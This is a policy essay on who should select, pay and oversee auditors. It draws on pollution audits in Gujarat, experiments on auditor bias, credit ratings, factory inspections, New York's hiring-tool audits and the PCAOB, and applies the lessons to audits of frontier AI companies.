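Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of who selects the auditor from everything else that changed in Gujarat, though in a much simpler setting. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) varied who could hire and fire the auditor and measured violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible in real audits. Their results suggest that auditors compromised their independence less when investors held that power instead of managers.

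The finding supports the idea that who selects the auditor matters in its own right. But it favors letting investors choose because they lose money when an audit is false, and the people who would suffer most from a catastrophic AI failure are mostly not shareholders. An investor in an AI company might welcome a lenient auditor if a clean report allowed an earlier launch and someone else bore the risk. The equivalent reform in AI would let whoever bears the harm choose the auditor, which in practice probably means a public body, or perhaps an insurer liable for the damage.

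Later experiments on auditor selection have often measured how independent an auditor appears, but a reform that reassures investors may still leave the audits as biased as before. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) studied how selection rules affect investment recommendations. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* compared replacing the whole audit firm every five years with replacing only the partner in charge. Nonprofessional investors saw no significant difference in independence between the two, but they trusted the auditor more when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit.

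### Who hired you?

Research by Moore and colleagues in 2010 found that affiliation with an interested party sways even private judgments. They tested members of the public and 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors had an average of five years' experience, and nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they worked for a potential outside investor.

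Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. A line in the instructions about who had hired them produced this difference, even though they had no fee to protect and no client to face afterward.

The eight-point gap is small, and its size probably doesn't carry over to real audits, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, while auditors approve the great majority of real accounts. The participants were also on their guard, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias." We can't tell from the approval rates which group judged better, because the cases had no agreed answer. The auditors working for the company may have been too lenient, or the ones working for the investor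 too harsh.

The researchers also had some auditors work out the right accounting for themselves before deciding whether to approve the company's version, and had others decide on approval first. The order made no significant difference. This counts against the hope that AI assessors would become less biased by writing down their own view of a risk before reading the company's, although the exercise might work better if they did it before seeing any of the company's material.

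### A flat fee did not remove the bias

In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues asked why the relationship with a client sways people. They recruited 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller, and an agent advising each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side publicly. Then each agent gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

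On average, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Some agents earned a flat $9, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. These different incentives had no statistically significant effect on the private estimates. Even agents on the flat fee leaned toward their side, though they gained nothing by helping it.

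This result is some evidence against reforms that change only how the auditor gets paid, but with 56 agents divided among two roles and three pay schemes, or about nine in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The agents also had only a few dollars at stake, and they had just spent time arguing for one side, which an auditor is not supposed to do. The result applies most directly to an auditor whose firm also advises the company, or to an evaluator who helps a developer write its safety framework and later assesses it.

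A third experiment, again with 112 members of the public, paid every agent the same flat fee and varied their personal contact with clients. Some agents never met their client, some only exchanged papers with them, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. Sellers' agents still gave higher figures than buyers' agents, about $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client leaned toward that client's interests by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance. The effect of personal contact is worth testing again with more people, because an embedded evaluator spends months alongside a company's staff.

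The agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of all the agents' estimates were that close. An AI assessor's confidence that it has stayed objective may be similarly unreliable.

These results are compatible with those from Gujarat because the auditors there were mostly cheating knowingly. Someone who records a reading of 145 without visiting the chimney knows that the number is made up, and back-checks and assignment can make that kind of cheating unprofitable. The laboratory participants were trying to be accurate but were still biased, even when they were paid more for accuracy. They favored buyers as well as sellers, so an auditor who feels answerable to a government agency could lean toward whatever the agency wants to hear.

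### How much of this applies to AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested who should choose or pay AI auditors. The Gujarat evidence applies most closely to compliance audits, because a second party can repeat them much as it would repeat a pollution reading. For example, if a company has promised to test every new model's hacking ability before release, a back-checker can review the same records and rerun the same tasks. The company would have to keep the tested version available, just as Gujarat's back-checkers had to visit soon after the auditor because a plant's emissions change. Scores also vary somewhat between runs, so the back-checker would need to know the normal spread before calling a different score an error.

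An adequacy assessment is harder to back-check, because two honest assessors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and either may be wrong. If careful, unbiased assessors disagreed on 30% of such questions, a contradictory second opinion would be weak evidence of bias, and a regulator could hardly punish anyone for it. Paying assessors for accuracy would be awkward too, because without a true answer to compare against, the bonus would go to those who best guessed the second assessor's opinion.

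The regulator could test whether some safeguards are adequate by paying a separate team to break them. If the team breaks safeguards that the first auditor had called sound, the auditor was wrong. A failed attempt leaves the question open, because a better team might have succeeded.

A laboratory study of AI auditors would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give qualified evaluators the same file on an invented company, tell half that the company had hired them and half that a public body had, and compare how many in each group approved the company's safety framework. The main difficulty would be finding participants, because matching the sample of 139 accountants would require a substantial share of the field's few hundred full-time specialists.

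A field trial like Gujarat's would be hard to interpret with so few frontier AI companies. If five took part and a lottery chose two to receive assigned auditors, there would be only ten possible pairs. The chosen pair would have the two most truthful audits one time in ten by luck alone.

Randomizing within companies would be more informative. If each company's audit covered 40 checkable claims, five companies would supply 200. A lottery could assign half of each company's claims to an auditor the company had chosen and half to one it had not, and a third party could back-check a sample from both. Claims from the same company are not independent, so 200 of them would provide less evidence than 200 separate plants. But the trial could use the same fee and back-checks for both auditors, and so measure the effect of letting the company choose its auditor, which the Gujarat experiment could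 not isolate.

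## What happened in markets where the audited firm pays

Companies often pay the credit rating agencies, factory inspectors and hiring software auditors that examine them. Researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned who paid the auditor, but nobody did so in these markets, so economists have had to use existing records. Those records cover many more companies and countries than the Gujarat trial, but when two groups of audits differ, the cause may be something other than who paid.

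### Two rating agencies that switched four years apart

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), two of the main American credit rating agencies, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid only Moody's.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it tended to rate the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P also switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

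Comparing S&P with Moody's helps separate the effect of S&P's switch from changes in the economy. Suppose ratings are on a numerical scale, where a higher number means a safer bond, and after July 1974 the average rises from 7.0 to 7.5 at S&P and from 7.2 to 7.5 at Moody's. Moody's did not change its way of charging in 1974, so its rise of 0.3 is presumably because the bonds became safer. Subtracting that from S&P's rise of 0.5 leaves 0.2 for the switch. The averages are invented, but the 0.2 matches the study's estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category. If every changed rating moved by one category, about one bond in five got a better rating.

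Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably carried higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating. If S&P had become more optimistic about every company, its other ratings should have risen too.

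The comparison can't rule out some other change at S&P in 1974 that affected only those bonds. It also shows that the ratings changed, but not which ones were right. In Gujarat, back-checks provided a second reading to compare with the auditor's. The bond comparison had no such check, so the higher rating may have been the more accurate one.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) defends that interpretation. It examines the same two switches and what later happened to the companies. After an agency began charging issuers, its ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default, and its more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The paper proposes that issuers share more private information with an agency when they have a contract with it. This could also explain why S&P raised only some ratings, since riskier companies may have more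 information that outsiders can't see.

If that is right, it supports the concern that a company may share less with an auditor it did not hire. The Gujarat trial could not test this. The parallel with AI is imperfect because an agency paid by investors had no comparable contract with the issuer, but an assigned AI auditor could have one with the company.

*Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (Beatty, Gillette and colleagues, 2019) examines what happened after Moody's and Fitch, another large agency, recalibrated their scales for municipal bonds. The change raised many ratings, although the borrowers' finances had not changed and the agencies had no better information about them. Afterward the two agencies earned higher fees and gained market share, as one would expect if issuers favor agencies that give higher ratings.

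But who pays an agency is a poor guide to how strict it is. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares S&P and Fitch, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. It finds that S&P is stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch is less strict and no more accurate. The agencies also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the effect of payment than the switch in 1974. It still suggests that an agency's methods and reputation can outweigh its incentives.

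### The rating board that Congress left optional

After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board, rather than the issuer, choose which agency gave a structured finance product its first rating. These products are investments built from pools of loans such as mortgages. His proposal is the most direct American precedent for assigning auditors to AI companies.

Congress put a weaker version into section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. The SEC had to study the problem. It then had to set up an assignment system, but only as far as it judged one necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors.

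SEC staff published the study as the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, it weighed three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on conflicts of interest, and other payment methods that would reward rating agencies for accuracy. The existing rule lets agencies that the issuer didn't hire see the same information as the hired agency and publish their own ratings. This allows a kind of back-check, but nobody is obliged to carry it out or pay for it.

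The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step, and the commissioners expressed no view on the study's findings. The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013 and never created the board.

Section 939F made that outcome possible because it required the SEC to act only if it concluded that assignment was necessary or appropriate. The SEC could therefore leave the issuer's choice in place without formally rejecting the board. It is less clear how much the commissioners' inaction was due to doubts about the design, to cost or to pressure from the industry.

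If Congress wants assigned AI auditors, it could avoid this by writing the assignment into the statute with a starting date. The statute could still let the agency substitute another system, but the agency would have to publish its reasons, and assignment would go ahead if it did nothing. Otherwise, an agency that is busy, divided or under pressure can keep the firm-pays model by continuing to study the alternatives.

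A rating board could have compared each agency's ratings with later defaults and given more work to the more accurate agencies. A body that assigned AI auditors would have to judge them mainly by having some of their audits independently repeated.

### Who pays for a factory inspection

Western brands often hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. The checks sometimes fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

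In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) recount that case and investigate what makes auditors record more or fewer violations. They obtained the records of one of the world's largest factory-auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The violations included child labor, excessive hours, pay below the minimum wage and blocked fire exits. They compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, should not distort the results.

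Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the factory seems to have chosen the auditor in only a small share of cases. The 8% may therefore be close to the effect of payment alone. In the bond market, by contrast, issuers gained the power to withhold the fee at the same time as they began to pay it.

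The gap is modest, perhaps because a factory that pays an auditor but can't dismiss it has little leverage over it. This fits the argument that the power to choose the next auditor matters more than the source of the money, but doesn't prove it, because the study had no group of factories that routinely chose their own auditors.

Short and colleagues included who paid for the audit in their analysis only to keep it from distorting their other results, and they acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could affect their findings. No one repeated the audits, so we can't tell whether auditors paid by buyers found more real problems or just recorded more trivial ones. Buyers aren't neutral either, since a brand that depends on a cheap supplier may prefer not to learn about problems with its fire exits. If so, even the figure of 6.5 violations could be too low.

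The auditors' training mattered at least as much as who paid them. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses recorded about one more violation per audit than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught specific skills, such as how to spot a falsified payroll. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more.

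If these results carry over to frontier AI, and a neutral body assigned poorly trained auditors, their lack of skill could outweigh the benefit of their independence.

Auditors also recorded 4% fewer violations when their team included someone who had audited the factory before, even after the researchers adjusted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Returning auditors may have grown friendlier with the managers, or kept looking where they had found problems last time. Either would be a reason to bring in new people now and then, but the effect is small and may not justify the cost of rotating auditors in frontier AI.

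### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the firm-pays model to AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion have had to get those tools independently audited every year and post a summary on their websites. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or in the result.

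The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

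In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a determined applicant could find the audits. In late 2023 they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, counting two reports that employers supplied afterward, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. A missing report might mean that the employer ignored the law, that the law didn't apply or that the employer didn't use such a tool. The researchers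 call this uncertainty "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet people who worked in the auditing industry said in interviews for a related study that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the 0.8 rule. Several auditing firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the report.

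A lawyer might well advise a client to do this. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, while a discrimination case based on the published numbers could cost much more. The auditors may have done honest work, but the public saw a flattering selection because their clients controlled what was published. Assigning the auditors would not have changed that unless they also filed their reports directly with an agency or a public register, which New York does not have.

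#### What the audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap overstates how many companies should have published an audit, because such software doesn't always make or influence decisions. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

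The audits also had gaps that could change their results. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and audits may leave those applicants out. Suppose that in the example above, another 40 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. The women's true selection rate would be 50 out of 140, or about 36%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that accounting for missing data could often bring acceptable published ratios below 0.8. They also criticize audits that relied on test data or that combined data in unclear ways.

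Much of this was legal because the rules were loose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city left auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access was a particular problem because most employers rent their tools. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor holds the model and its training data, so the auditor may not get to see either.

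In a frontier AI audit, the equivalent of the missing applicants might be models that the company never mentioned. If nobody had specified whether the company's list should include models used only by staff, an auditor could test every listed model accurately and still give a misleading picture.

#### The regulator's own review

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked 32 posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

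The Comptroller in effect back-checked the regulator and found that department staff hadn't used their own formal procedure for reviewing audits or consulted the city's technology office. The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. Relying on complaints was a weak strategy anyway, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

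This is a warning for proposals to send AI audit findings to a federal agency. The department could read the published reports but still overlooked most of the possible problems that the Comptroller's staff found. A frontier AI audit would be much longer and more technical than a table of selection rates, and the agency would need staff who could notice what was missing. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

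### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies the same model to much larger companies. It requires audits of whether "very large online platforms" comply with the act, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The paper adds that, more generally, laws often leave unclear what it means to audit an AI system.

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large online platform must commission and pay for an audit every year. The auditor must be independent, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and faces limits on selling the platform other services. The European Commission and a national regulator receive the report, and the platform later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information.

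The act therefore has a stronger reporting requirement than Local Law 144, because a platform cannot lawfully keep an unfavorable report from the regulator. But the platform still chooses its next auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, although it can't keep the same one beyond a set number of consecutive years. The Commission could test how much this choice affects audit findings by paying a second auditor to repeat part of a sample of audits. That would work best for clear-cut duties, such as giving users a way to appeal the removal of a post.

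### Biased findings, vague standards and missing enforcement

These markets have different kinds of problems, and changing who appoints the auditor would fix only one kind. For example, one AI company promised to test each model's hacking ability before release but ran the test two days late.

If the auditor knows the test was late but reports that it was on time, the finding is biased. An assigned auditor would have less reason to make a false report, and a back-check would probably expose it. The factory audits paid for by suppliers and S&P's ratings after 1974 may have been biased in this way.

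A company's framework might never define "release." If staff have used the model for three months, a few business customers for two weeks, and the public since yesterday, one auditor could honestly call the test late and another could honestly call it early. If the auditor were chosen by lottery, the answer would depend on who was drawn. The framework needs a clearer definition, which someone other than the company may have to write. Many of the gaps in New York's bias audits also came from unclear definitions.

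Finally, even if the auditor correctly reports that the test was late, its independence makes no difference when the agency doesn't read the report or has no power to act on it. The agency needs qualified staff, access to the company's records and penalties large enough to matter. New York's department lacked some of these and failed to use the expertise it had.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Employers in New York had little reason to press an auditor for a better impact ratio, because no ratio was illegal under the local law and they could keep a bad report to themselves. If the city set a passing mark of 0.8, forced every employer to publish its report and fined those that failed, employers would have a strong reason to seek a lenient auditor. The same could happen in frontier AI if Congress gave audits serious consequences, such as delaying a model's release, while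 companies continued to choose their own auditors.

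## How a federal board oversees financial auditors

American public companies pay for their own audits, even though those audits have serious consequences. Congress tries to keep the auditors honest by supervising them through the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). People propose this model for AI more often than any other. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want research on how to design a "PCAOB-for-AI."

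Congress created the board through the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, in response to the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used fraudulent accounting for years. Until the Act, the accounting profession had largely regulated itself. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services, and destroyed documents related to the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

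### What Congress changed and what it left alone

A company's managers no longer hire its auditor. Under the U.S. Code, the audit committee of the company's board appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, and the company must pay whatever the committee agrees to. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company or have other ties to it. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, which is a finance chief choosing who checks their own figures. They would help less in AI, because even independent directors answer to shareholders, and most of the people at risk are not shareholders.

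The act also restricts consulting by barring auditors from selling an audit client any of eight listed services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems, or any other service the PCAOB adds to the list. They may sell other services, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The SEC had backed down from such a ban in 2000, but Congress enacted one after Enron.

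The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step aside after five consecutive years. The firm can stay indefinitely, so it retains its knowledge of the company but also its interest in the fee. The rule therefore addresses personal ties more than financial ones. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

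Creating the PCAOB was the largest change. Firms that audit public companies must register with the board, which inspects them, writes rules for their work and punishes violations. It does not choose companies' auditors.

The SEC appoints the board's five full-time members after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, so the board always has some accounting expertise but accountants never hold a majority. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, and the act allows it to match private-sector pay. Giving an AI board the same freedom would partly answer the objection that governments can't hire the right experts, although few public bodies could match what frontier AI companies pay.

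A levy funds most of the board's work. The SEC (2026) set it at $306.0 million for 2026, with public companies paying $280.3 million and brokers and dealers paying the rest. Public companies therefore pay both the auditor their directors selected and the board that inspects that auditor. An audit firm can't weaken the board by withholding money, but the SEC can, because it approves the board's budget and the levy every year.

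### Who hears about a problem

An auditor's opinion goes to investors with the company's accounts. The auditor also reports to the company's audit committee on matters such as disagreements with management over accounting. Neither report goes to the PCAOB for approval. The board's inspectors see the auditor's files only if they select that audit for review, usually the following year.

Financial auditing is therefore a poor precedent for sending every audit finding to a federal agency. Its closest rule is section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires certain illegal acts to be reported to the SEC when the company fails to deal with them. Suppose an auditor discovers that a manufacturer's sales director bribed an official to win a contract worth a tenth of the company's revenue.

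1. The auditor determines whether someone probably broke the law, and how fines or other costs would affect the accounts.
2. It informs management "as soon as practicable" and makes sure the audit committee knows. It can skip this step only if the illegal act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The company gets a chance to act. In this case, the chief executive does nothing and the directors let it pass. If the bribe has a material effect on the accounts, and the inaction would probably cause the auditor to resign or depart from its standard opinion, the auditor must report its conclusions to the full board of directors.
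4. The directors receive the report on Monday. The company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. No copy arrives. The auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. It can resign instead, but the report is still due on Wednesday.

The SEC can fine an auditor that willfully fails to make a required report to the agency. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they tell the SEC.

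The one-day deadlines begin only after the first three steps, which could take weeks. If the company fires the sales director and corrects its accounts, the auditor never has to contact the SEC. Managers therefore have a reason to fix problems quickly and keep talking to their auditor. This partly answers the worry that companies will hide things from an auditor who reports to the government.

An AI version would need a different trigger. A company that skips a cyberattack test it promised may have broken only its own framework, and the lapse might not affect its accounts. Congress would have to make such lapses illegal or list the ones that auditors must report, and judge their seriousness by the danger to the public. The AI version would also need a shorter reporting process for emergencies, because a model already in use could do harm while the auditor and the directors argue.

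Section 10A dates from 1995, so it was already law when Enron collapsed. A duty to report does little if the auditor doesn't look for the problem or won't admit that it has found one.

### What the inspection results measure

The board catches such auditors mainly through inspections. Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, and some at random. The best-known result is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms.

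| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| *These four combined* | *26%* | *20%* | *8%* |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. PCAOB inspectors mostly review the auditor's file to see whether the work supports the opinion, rather than repeating the measurements as the pollution back-checkers in Gujarat did. An auditor who skipped half the work could still have reached the right answer by luck, or because the company was honest.

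The deficiency rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are and which audits they choose. For the four largest firms, it rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). Their auditing may have got worse during the pandemic, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Two people who worked at the board distrust the figures for opposite reasons. Christina Ho, a board member for more than four years, argues in the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* that inspectors inflated the earlier deficiency rates by penalizing auditors for missing paperwork even when their conclusions were right. She points out that companies have had to correct their published accounts less often over the past decade, while the deficiency rate rose.

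George Kramer, a lawyer at the board for 12 years, thinks the latest rates may be too low. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that if the trend since 2022 had continued, the four largest firms would have had a rate of about 17% in 2025, twice the actual figure. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. Kramer suspects that the board, or perhaps the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed.

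Kramer's evidence is circumstantial. Audit firms see a draft of each inspection report and have 30 days to contest it before the board publishes the final version. In 2025 the reports on the four largest firms all had the same date. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated May 21, PwC's followed three weeks later, and EY's, which showed by far the biggest improvement, was dated July 22. The board's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of any decision about the firm. He admits that he is speculating and that the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so the board can't easily show that he is wrong, if he is.

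An AI oversight board could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, with sensitive details removed.

### Whether inspections improve audits

Academics have found better evidence by comparing auditors who face inspection with auditors who don't. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied the auditors of foreign companies that sold shares in the United States. All of these auditors were subject to the board's rules, but the board could inspect only some of them because some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in.

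The auditors open to inspection warned investors more often that a client might not survive, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may have tightened other rules at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide, but it fits the incentive argument well.

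Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB inspections improve the quality of internal control audits?*, studied what audit firms did after inspectors criticized them. Firms with more deficiencies in their audits of clients' financial controls later issued more adverse opinions about such controls. They issued more of these opinions to companies whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that the firms had become more accurate and not just more cautious. They also charged higher fees, presumably because better work took longer.

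Both studies are evidence for inspecting auditors. Neither compares auditors chosen by the company with auditors assigned by someone else, so they don't show how much more an AI regulator could gain by assigning auditors as well as inspecting them.

### The leak to KPMG

Inspections also work less well if the audit firm knows which files the inspectors will open. From 2015 to 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. One PCAOB employee took inspection plans with him when he left to join KPMG. A second leaked information before joining the firm, and a third leaked information while hoping to be hired there. KPMG staff then reviewed the listed audits again to make the files look better to inspectors. The SEC later fined the firm.

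This kind of capture grew out of the job market and was narrower than lobbying for weak rules, since no one distorted the board's official policy. Firms value people who know how their inspectors think, and inspectors who want a job at one have a reason to please a future employer. The problem would be worse in frontier AI, where the same few hundred specialists could work for the regulator, the auditors or the companies. A board could require inspectors to wait a year or two before joining a firm they had inspected, though this would make recruitment harder. Waiting until the last minute to choose which files to inspect would have less of a downside and leave less information to leak.

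### A board that the SEC can replace

Congress originally protected PCAOB members from political pressure by allowing the SEC to remove them only for good cause. It was generally understood that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that these two layers of protection together gave the president too little control over officials who exercise federal power. It struck down the board members' protection but let the PCAOB continue, so the SEC can now remove members without cause. An AI oversight board built as a private nonprofit under a federal agency would face the same limit on protecting its members from removal.

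Some Republicans wanted to go further and abolish the board. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved its work to the SEC. Christina Ho supports such a merger because Congress would then control the funding and the inspectors would have to follow the same procedural rules as other federal officials.

Opponents worried about losing experienced staff. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, warned that the disruption to inspections could last years and that the work needed at least 480 experienced people, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, called the claim that the move would reduce the deficit a "contrivance." The plan failed because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill, so it would have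 needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority, as Radical Compliance's *DC Dithers Over PCAOB, State AI Laws* (2025) reported.

The SEC then changed the board without a new law. It replaced all but one of the members and cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019, as the SEC noted when it appointed him in January 2026. His retirement date satisfies the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that an accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years.

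The SEC is also building its own enforcement team for auditing cases. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests this may mean the SEC will take over as the main enforcer against bad auditors. A practical argument for the change is that the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant has said that firms drag them out for years to delay the publicity.

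In June, Logothetis set out plans to overhaul inspections. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board would close its Office of the Investor Advocate. By November, the board had approved a further budget cut, to $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

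Some of these changes may be sensible, but a board that looked well protected in 2002 now depends heavily on whoever controls the SEC. The levy protects it from the audit firms much better than from the government. Anyone designing a similar board for AI should assume that hostile or indifferent officials will run it at some point, and should write its most important duties, such as carrying out yearly inspections and publishing the results, into the statute.

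### How well the model fits AI

A financial auditor works with accounting standards, which govern how a company reports its finances (for example, when to count a sale as revenue), and auditing standards, which govern how the auditor checks those reports. Hohl (2025), in *Statement In Connection With The 2025 AICPA Conference*, describes how the SEC oversees a separate body for each set of standards, the Financial Accounting Standards Board for accounting and the PCAOB for auditing.

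AI has no settled standards for companies or for those who evaluate them. Each company writes its own safety framework, and AEF-1 is only a first attempt at standards for evaluators. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems as a whole, found that more than half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits look more like evaluations.

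Sarbanes-Oxley gave the PCAOB 270 days to show that it was ready to start work. That was realistic because the board could adopt standards that accountants had already written. An AI oversight board with the same deadline would have few existing standards to adopt.

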